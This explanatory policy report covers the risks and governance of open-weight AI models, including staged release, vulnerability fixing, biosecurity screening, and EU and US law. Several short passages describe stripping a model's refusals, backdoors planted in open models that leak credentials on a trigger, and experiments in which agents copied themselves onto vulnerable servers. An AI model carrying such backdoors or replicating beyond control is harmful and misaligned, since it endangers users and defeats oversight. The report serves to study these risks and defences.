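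The argument for withholding a new model's weights is stronger when the model would be cheaper to run, easier to alter or better at some dangerous task than the one already available. A limit also works better if many developers adopt it at once, because each then has less reason to fear falling behind competitors. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the top tier, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. This would depend on every recipient keeping the weights secure.

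The test result can also go out of date after release, as better training methods appear. A developer who releases a model just below the limit is therefore assuming that nobody will find a much better way to use it. Leaving a margin below the limit would reduce the risk, but no study establishes how large the margin should be.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer who is unsure can give access gradually. It might start with a few testers, then sell access through its own service, and publish the weights only if nothing worrying happens. During the hosted stage, the developer can still see how people use the model and can withdraw it.

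A developer can also let customers fine-tune the model through the service. Most companies that allow this screen the training data to prevent abuse. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing an open release should instead leave the data unrestricted and watch how customers use the service, since users will face no restrictions once they have the weights.

Z.ai and Moonshot already release models in stages, but they published the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 within about two weeks. A short hosted stage can reveal accidents and common kinds of abuse, but is unlikely to reveal a patient attacker, who can wait for the download. It also helps little if the developer has already promised a release date and has no plan for stopping the release.

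Researchers are looking for intermediate stages of release, in which outsiders hold only part of a model. In a split deployment, users run most of the layers on their own machines, and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The user's machine and the server have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and can do so easily when the hidden part is small. Nobody knows how much of a large model the developer would have to keep back.

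Two other ideas are further from practical use. Hardware locking ties a model to approved chips, which many users do not have. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so a developer could release an encrypted model and still control who used it. Existing homomorphic encryption systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but the leading open models have trillions.

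### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues divide the unsolved technical problems into five areas. They also read the documentation of the most downloaded open model from each of ten developers, all released between January and October 2025, to find out which methods the developers reported using for safety:

| Area | Open problems | Developers reporting any such method, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
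| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter many languages, media and sizes of model; how abilities emerge from harmless data | 6 |
| Training methods | Unlearning that survives tampering; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; models that resist using harmful text they retrieve | 0 |
| Tests of altered models | Shared benchmarks; which alterations reveal the worst case; how to find the most informative attacks and defences; how to test thousands of models | 1 |
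| Staged release | Protecting the layers kept private; making split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption can work | 0 |
| Tracing models | Watermarks that survive alteration; working out which model came from which; proving how a developer trained a model | 0 |

Only OpenAI reported testing an altered model. Six developers mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, but two of them wrote no more than three sentences about it, and some of the descriptions concerned later training, not pretraining. Developers may use methods they don't mention, and the survey predates the leading open models of 2026, including those that Z.ai and Moonshot released in stages. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public sign that leading developers of open models thoroughly test what their models can do without safeguards.

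Better tracing would help investigators after a release. A watermark in the weights could identify the model behind an attack, but current watermarks can disappear when someone compresses, fine-tunes or merges a model, all of which people do for ordinary reasons. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. Doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods work poorly on models with several parents.

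With a proof of training, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it had filtered certain documents out of its training data, without revealing the rest. Outsiders currently have to trust the developer, or retrain the model and see how quickly it learns. These proofs take far too much computation for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and a proof about the data would still not establish that the model was safe.

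Apart from the technical problems, private developers have little incentive to pay for safeguards that a determined user can eventually remove, as Casper and colleagues point out. A developer that filters its training data pays for the work and risks making its model worse at neighbouring subjects, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use the model. Some major developers also hinder independent research by refusing legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, or by forbidding such tests in their terms of use.

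## Defences outside the model

Developers have little reason to pay for safeguards that users can remove, so much of the protection has to come from people who have no control over the model. Software companies can fix flaws before attackers find them, DNA suppliers can refuse orders, and police can follow payments and stolen data. These defences can work whichever model an attacker uses, although several depend on an outside company seeing part of the attack. Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In 2026 defenders used much of that time to find software flaws, and they found far more than anyone could fix.

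### The preparation window

AISI describes the four-to-seven-month lag of open models behind closed ones as a window for defenders. During that time, people with access to the best closed models can prepare for abilities that will later be available without the same safeguards.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this purpose in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company gave Mythos Preview to the Linux Foundation and to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that OpenAI reserved the strongest defensive abilities of GPT-5.6 for members of a similar programme, Daybreak. OpenAI also gave defenders early access to GPT-6 Astra.

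Mozilla, one of the partners that used the time well, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. In June, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Less than five months after Glasswing began, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test of exploit building. For at least one dangerous skill, Mythos's lead was therefore shorter than either forecast.

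In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Her argument starts from the observation that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. One example is Kimi K2.5, which caught up with Grok 4.

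A government might be able to watch the few companies that can train the best models. But keeping a particular ability from everyone, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, would mean watching more and more people as the necessary computers became common. Toner expects such permanent restrictions to be both invasive and ineffective. She does support short delays, because releasing models later gives defenders more time between when a danger becomes clear and when the ability is widely available. Better forecasts can also give them more time by making the danger clear sooner.

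In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue for adaptation, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They see it as a complement to controls on AI development, which become less practical as the number of developers grows.

### How much of the window it takes to fix a flaw

Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking skill and its developer gives defenders access on the same day. Finding flaws can be quick. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in two weeks. Fixing them takes longer. The security company Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report to a program's maintainers and the day a large organisation has installed the fix, according to Help Net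 Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). If defenders find the flaw after two weeks, then

time to spare = window − half a month − time from report to installed fix.

| | Fix installed 3 months after the report | Fix installed 5 months after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 4 months | Half a month to spare | 1.5 months too late |
| Window of 7 months | 3.5 months to spare | 1.5 months to spare |

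Most defenders in this example finish in time, but only because they found the flaw almost at once. If the window is four months and the repair takes three, they have to find the flaw within the first month. If the window is seven months and the repair takes five, they have two months to find it. Any flaw they find later will still be unrepaired on some machines when open models catch up.

Engineering accounts for a fairly small part of the delay. The Indian Express reports that maintainers took about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos, and companies commonly spend another two to six weeks testing a fix before installing it. Together, these steps take four to eight of the roughly 13 to 22 weeks. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for databases to list the flaw, for commercial scanners to be able to detect it, and for a public warning, which most companies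 wait for before starting serious work. About 95 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May had no public warning yet.

Tuskira's figure is an estimate of how the process works rather than a measurement, and some organisations are much faster or slower. Testing takes longer for embedded, cryptographic and regulated components. Some flaws also affect many products. For example, one in the image-processing program ImageMagick can affect at least 18 other software packages, each of which needs an updated version. Website owners who run unsupported versions of PHP may never get a fix.

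Publishing a fix can also end the window early for people who install it late. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. GLM-5.3 has since done similar work on Firefox. Organisations with weak defences are also at risk from less advanced models. According to The Decoder, UK AISI and CAISI judged in July that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once given access.

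### What Project Glasswing has fixed

The worked example assumes that someone writes a fix. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, about 12 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, but 1,596 dated from 22 May or earlier. Even if all 629 fixes were for these older reports, about 61 per cent of the older reports would still have had no known fix after more than five months. Some of them were probably duplicates or mistakes, which need no fix of their own.

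VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, with only 15 new fixes since early September. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's higher figure also includes fixes that maintainers published without replying to its report. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings.

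Neither count includes flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fix in their own products, and outsiders cannot see those fixes. Early access probably helps such companies most, since they have engineers who can act on what the model finds.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed the important flaws before attackers learned of them.

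A shortage of people to check the findings slows the process. External security firms had examined only about 17 per cent of the findings, and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. In October, Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic released a scanner that maintainers can use themselves and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them.

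This speeds up reporting but gives the maintainers more work. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as minor. Curl receives so many reports that, since late October, it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public. That saves the developers time, but attackers can read the reports too.

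Checking AI bug reports carefully before sending them may lead to more repairs. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller search and includes a reproducible demonstration with every report, says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. Although he has an interest in promoting his method and his 15 projects may have been easier to work with, that rate is far above Glasswing's 12 per cent.

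### DNA suppliers, disease monitoring and stockpiles

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Published weights have no such physical bottleneck, but a biological attack still needs materials. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence would usually have to order DNA. A supplier can compare the order with the sequences of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse the sale. These checks work the same way whether the customer's instructions came from a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

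Righetti's formula for the annual risk of an engineered epidemic includes the share of capable people whom nobody stops. If screening halved that share, the annual risk in his scenario with AI coaching would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 per cent. Halving is only an illustration, and the real effect depends on how many suppliers take part and how good their checks are.

Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example to follow, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Suppliers can still screen purchases voluntarily, but a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't. A model running privately can't make a supplier complete a sale, though it might help the buyer write a convincing explanation for the purchase.

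Disease monitoring and stockpiles reduce the damage after a pathogen is released. Monitoring may reveal an outbreak while it is still small enough to contain. Stockpiled masks and other protective equipment can then slow its spread while researchers work on a vaccine. Toner also suggests investing in treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and in the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. She offers the list as a sketch and says she is not an expert in biosecurity. None of these measures depends on knowing what an attacker asked a model, so running the model privately does not help the attacker get around them.

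The buffer may already have ended for one danger, models helping novices to create known pathogens. Toner thought that this buffer had begun when she wrote. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help. In late 2025, by the rough estimate in the section on biological weapons, open models reached the level at which closed developers add biological safeguards. The Boston laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that this level is dangerous. If it is, the buffer has ended, and any measure that takes years to build will come too late to be ready within it.

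### Companies that host models or rent out computers

A company that hosts an open model can screen every request. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five prominent hosts: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI. None described a mandatory classifier that covers every request and answer. Where a host offered a classifier, customers could generally configure it or decide whether to use it. The companies may do more than they document, but RUSI says nothing compels them to, and an attacker can search for a host without safeguards.

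Hosts often rent their chips from another company, as do some people who run a model themselves. That company knows who pays and how much computing power they use, but would not normally read the requests sent to the model. It could check customers' identities and close accounts after complaints. This would deter some criminals, though others already get access to AI through resellers and stolen credentials.

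The owner would find it hard to spot a suspicious customer just by how many chips they rent, because Kimi K3 runs on a single eight-chip server, which plenty of ordinary businesses rent. Toner similarly argues that export controls might limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips but are useless for stopping someone from putting eight in a basement.

An attacker who buys the hardware avoids both hosting and rental companies. RUSI estimates that a server able to run Kimi K3 costs about £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. The purchase price equals roughly six and a half to eight and a half months of rent, before electricity and staff. A government or a successful criminal group could afford that. Most individual fraudsters could not, so checks by hosting and rental companies would still affect them unless a smaller model was good enough.

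Investigators can look for signs that someone is building a weapon even when they can't see that person's requests to a model, because the person also has to buy materials and work in a laboratory. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that the chance of detecting weapons-related misuse "has gone out the window" now that strong models can run without a connection to a large data centre, but this is right only for the requests themselves.

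### Platforms that distribute models

A platform such as Hugging Face can take down versions of a model that no longer refuse harmful requests. This mainly stops people who don't know how to make such a version themselves. These versions were still easy to find on Hugging Face in 2026.

Taking down modified models that no longer refuse requests does not affect anyone who already has a copy, and a skilled attacker can make one from the original weights. Takedowns also hinder defenders, because the original model's refusals can obstruct someone investigating a break-in.

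Platforms can do more about altered models that endanger the people who download them. Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, which then revealed a software project's credentials whenever a certain trigger appeared. In another experiment, changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters was enough to plant a backdoor. A business can protect itself by checking the developer's cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file is the one the developer published, but many models are unsigned. Platforms also scan files for malicious code, but security researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating a scan as a guarantee.

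A signature protects only people who want the original. It does nothing to stop an attacker who altered the model on purpose.

### Police investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to commit investment and romance fraud and to impersonate law enforcement. RUSI cites the case as an example of criminal use of closed models. If the scammers had run an open model on their own machines, police would have had to start their investigation with the victims, payments or messages.

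Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the authorities intercept communications, obtain records about them, and hack into equipment ("equipment interference"). Only telecommunications operators have an enforceable duty to help, but the Act defines the term widely enough to cover many organisations (The Register, 2017), so it might include a company that hosts a model. RUSI wants the government to clarify how the powers apply to open models before the use of these models in serious crime becomes routine, so that police have the guidance, skills and contacts they need.

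When people host a model themselves, police can't ask a model provider for records of how they used it. Police could still seek records from a company that rents out the server, or try to seize or hack a suspect's own machine. But they would usually need a suspect first, whereas a company that monitors requests to its model can discover one.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that attacks are hard to trace to a particular open model, because the developer has no record of its use and the attacker can disable any watermark. He recommends that countries and companies share intelligence about AI-driven attacks quickly. The ARTEX investigations show how useful this could be, although they relied partly on attackers leaving their files exposed. Police can also solve many cases without identifying the model, since theft is a crime whichever program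 the thief used.

The British government launched a national centre called PoliceAI in June 2026, with £75 million over three years. Its new Policing AI Threat Hub will lead the police response to AI-enabled crime, according to the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. The centre also plans to give forces tools for detecting deepfakes, which could help whether a criminal used a closed or an open model.

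### When institutions are slower than the window

Toner herself warns that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent serious harm. In her worst case, rapid progress creates several new threats within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

Official timetables suggest the concern is reasonable. PoliceAI will test its tools for handling digital evidence in up to ten police forces during 2026–27 and extend them to the rest in 2027. Its budget runs for three years, long enough to contain five to nine windows of four to seven months. Regulators can issue warnings faster. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sent its *Letter to operators of an essential service* a week after ministers had written to business leaders. The letter told operators to assess and reduce the risks from advanced AI, but they still had to do that work.

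The speed of progress is also hard to predict. AISI twice revised its estimate of how fast hacking abilities were growing within a few months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An early version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. The later version was also the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulated industrial control system. An organisation's plans based on the early version would have been out of date by then.

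Toner also worries that new techniques could suddenly make published models better at hacking. Tests by the security company Semgrep provide some evidence for this. Its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that the largest differences came from the software around a model, which directs it to the parts of a program worth attacking, rather than from the choice of model. Attackers can improve that software at any time after a release, so the release date is only a rough guide to when defenders' time to prepare runs out.

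Defensive work is still useful if it misses the deadline. A fix that a company installs two months late still protects it from later attacks, and a stockpile of masks would also help in a natural pandemic. The damage depends on how many people remain unprotected and for how long, which is a reason to start with the slowest organisations as well as those best able to use an advanced model.

Toner limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but no experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves. Some of the same measures would also hinder a rogue agent. In the replication experiments by Air and colleagues, every server the agents took over had a known type of flaw. Repairing such flaws and checking who rents powerful servers would leave an agent with fewer places to copy itself. An agent that could find new flaws on its own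 would be much harder to contain in this way.

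## What laws and governments can reach

DNA suppliers and hosting companies mostly decide for themselves whether to check their customers. Governments could require such checks. They can also impose duties on developers before a model is released, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The European Union imposes such duties for the most capable open-weight models, wherever the developer is based. In the United States, California and New York have laws for developers that train models on a very large scale, while the federal government has a voluntary testing programme that excludes open models. American officials considered restricting Chinese open models in July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, but dropped the idea for the time being when much of the technology industry objected.

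### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, offering a model for download from a public repository counts as placing it on the market. Moonshot and Z.ai therefore come under the Act when they publish weights that Europeans can download.

The Act normally requires a developer to write technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and a description of the model's architecture, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The guidelines do not accept licences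 that require some users to negotiate a separate commercial agreement. GLM-5.3 would probably qualify, because Z.ai released it under the MIT licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably would not, because large hosting businesses need Moonshot's agreement.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that a highly capable model could cause large-scale harm. Developers of such models must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

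The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 took a little over half of that. Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses. K3 uses about 103 billion weights per token. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models, then

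training computation = 6 × 103 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That would be about twice the European threshold, not counting the computation for reinforcement learning. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable, which matters because developers keep reaching the same ability with less computation.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That would end a closed model's use in Europe, but people would keep their copies of an open model even if the developer took down its own files.

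The Act also does little about people who alter a model. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals can take minutes, so a person who publishes a stripped version would not have a developer's duties. But a company that builds a model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its licence.

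### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. They must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies.

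SB 53 does not exempt open weights. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. By the estimate above, however, K3's training took less than a quarter of the computation that would bring Moonshot under the law. The full set of duties is more likely to apply to Meta and Amazon, whose revenues far exceed 500 million dollars, if their open models took enough computation to train.

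The law does not allow California to block a release or order a withdrawal. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but this requirement covered only the copies under their own control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Massachusetts is considering its own law, and closed developers support different versions. Anthropic endorsed one that requires independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and lets the attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed one without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

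Congress could override these laws. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In return, developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in revenue would face audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The revenue threshold would spare start-ups and universities the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt a small company that publishes a dangerous model.

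### The federal framework and open models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary programme for AI models with advanced hacking skills. Officials measure those skills with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this programme to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models.

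The White House explained the resulting framework to American AI companies on 4 August. It said the tests would not apply to Chinese open-weight models, according to people familiar with the meeting cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American open-weight models are also outside the review, though they might face it later if their abilities improve sharply.

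Other reporting supports this account. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a framework that applies to closed models and explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. In late November, Reuters again reported that the administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through the tests. But the White House completed the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check its exact terms. The journalists may also have relied on some of the same sources.

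Including Chinese models would have made little difference, because the programme depends on cooperation. One source told Axios that American companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, and that "China doesn't care about that." The government can also test published weights without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then everyone else can download the model too.

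Other measures in the executive order do not depend on which model an attacker uses. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. It also made it a priority for the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

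### Foreign developers and copies already downloaded

| Regime | Whom it binds | Treatment of open weights | What authorities can do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Fewer duties, unless the model has systemic risk | Demand information, test the model, fine the developer, order a withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for large companies | No exemption | Receive incident reports and seek penalties from large companies |
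| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | No exemption | Receive incident reports and seek penalties |
| US federal framework | Nobody, since developers volunteer | Left out | Nothing under the framework itself |

Enforcing a rule against a foreign developer is easiest when the developer earns money in the country concerned. The EU could threaten Moonshot's sales of hosted access to European customers. A developer that only publishes files, with no staff, bank account or paying customers in Europe, has much less to lose.

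A government can act against companies on its own territory instead. It could order a repository to remove a model, ban cloud providers from hosting it, or ban businesses from using it. Lawful businesses would mostly comply, but an attacker could download the model from a repository in another country or use an existing copy. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* therefore describes an outright American ban on downloadable models as nearly impossible to enforce.

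Criminal law still applies to the attacker. It can deter people who fear arrest and punish those the police catch, but many of the hackers in the ARTEX campaigns appear to work from China, beyond the reach of American courts.

Governments can therefore act most effectively before the weights are released. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, they had about two weeks or less. Even if Moonshot had joined the American programme, the 30 days that the executive order allows for government access would have been longer than the time between K3's launch and the planned release of its weights. The British and American institutes that tested K3 during that time had no power to delay the release.

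### The July 2026 dispute

K3's launch on 16 July revived proposals that American officials had rejected a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the government had considered four measures in 2025:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence
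- a security advisory from the NSA and the White House's cyber office, to discourage businesses from using the models
- an executive order that would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, and K3 had strengthened the case of those more concerned about national security. The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent several weeks discussing stronger intervention, including sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays this account from The New York Times, which based it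 on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures.

Supporters of restrictions feared hidden backdoors, cyberattacks and dependence on a rival state. They also objected that Chinese companies might have copied American models cheaply and then undercut them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time.

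Opponents thought a ban would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Critics call this regulatory capture, where established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, worried about researchers, who need models they can modify and study freely.

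In the industry letter of 24 July, Microsoft and the other signatories argue against "premature restrictions". They say open weights help defenders as well as businesses, because an organisation can choose a cheap, specialised model for routine work, adapt it to its own data, and avoid being locked into one supplier. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

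OpenAI signed within days, although it had been warning policymakers about powerful open models earlier the same week. A spokesperson said that progress by Chinese developers was a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, not an argument against openness. Anthropic did not sign. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) described it as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google still share.

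### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent misuse, because people who want to carry out cyber or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his aim.

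He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes its models. The most dangerous model might be one that Chinese developers train in secret and give only to the army and the security ministry.

Amodei proposed three measures in place of a ban. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. It should deter companies from secretly distilling American models on an industrial scale. Developers everywhere should have to test sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

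The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This and Amodei's account can both be true, since chip controls and penalties for distillation restrict Chinese companies without banning open models. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies had proposed banning open-source models. The source did not name the labs, so the remark does not disprove Anthropic's denial.

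Mandatory testing would address misuse more directly than a ban on business use, because it could stop a dangerous model from reaching attackers. The tests would also be harder for open models to pass, since a fair test has to include what skilled people could do with a model after removing its safeguards. Anthropic's closed models would therefore have an advantage even under identical rules. Amodei wants to use test results to judge whether open models are riskier, and hopes new training methods will make open models safer.

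Amodei acknowledges that the proposal also needs China's agreement. Without it, American developers of open models would have to pass tests that their strongest competitors could ignore. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because a biological attack would threaten China too. The letter's signatories also want rigorous testing, but want protections to respond to demonstrated harms. Amodei wants developers to test for biological danger before anyone is hurt, which matters most for irreversible harms.

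### Concentration of power and money

The letter presents open weights as a protection against concentrated power. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a fault in one could affect much of the economy, and a handful of companies would control access to a critical technology. Customers of Claude Fable 5 experienced this dependence when they lost access in June.

Amodei is more worried about concentration in the hands of states. Open weights may help people who live under a repressive government, because they can run a model without asking permission. They can also help the government, which has far more computers to run the same model on and does not have to publish its improvements. Publishing American models would give smaller companies and citizens more independence, but would not stop an authoritarian state from secretly building a stronger model.

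Users of open-weight models still depend on the developer for the next version. Both sides of the dispute also have money at stake. NVIDIA gains when more organisations run their own models, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* notes. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, and cheap open models threaten the income their value depends on. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

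These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't determine who is right. Amodei's argument that criminals would ignore a ban on business use would be just as strong if Anthropic published its weights, and NVIDIA's profits don't reduce the risk of depending on a few closed providers.

### Controls on chips and distillation

Both sides distinguish ordinary distillation from secret copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called legitimate distillation vital for making smaller, more efficient models but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The letter calls for targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying, and Amodei wrote that he wanted the same.

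The distinction may be hard to apply, because a developer can hide its requests behind many accounts, and similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other. Advocates of open models fear that a broad rule could also restrict models that were built independently. If the government proved a violation, sanctions could hurt the developer's business, but the published model would remain available.

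Chip controls also affect only future models. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot, which Kratsios accused of using restricted chips, can use about 20,000 NVIDIA chips through an agreement with Alibaba. American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

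On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress also want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

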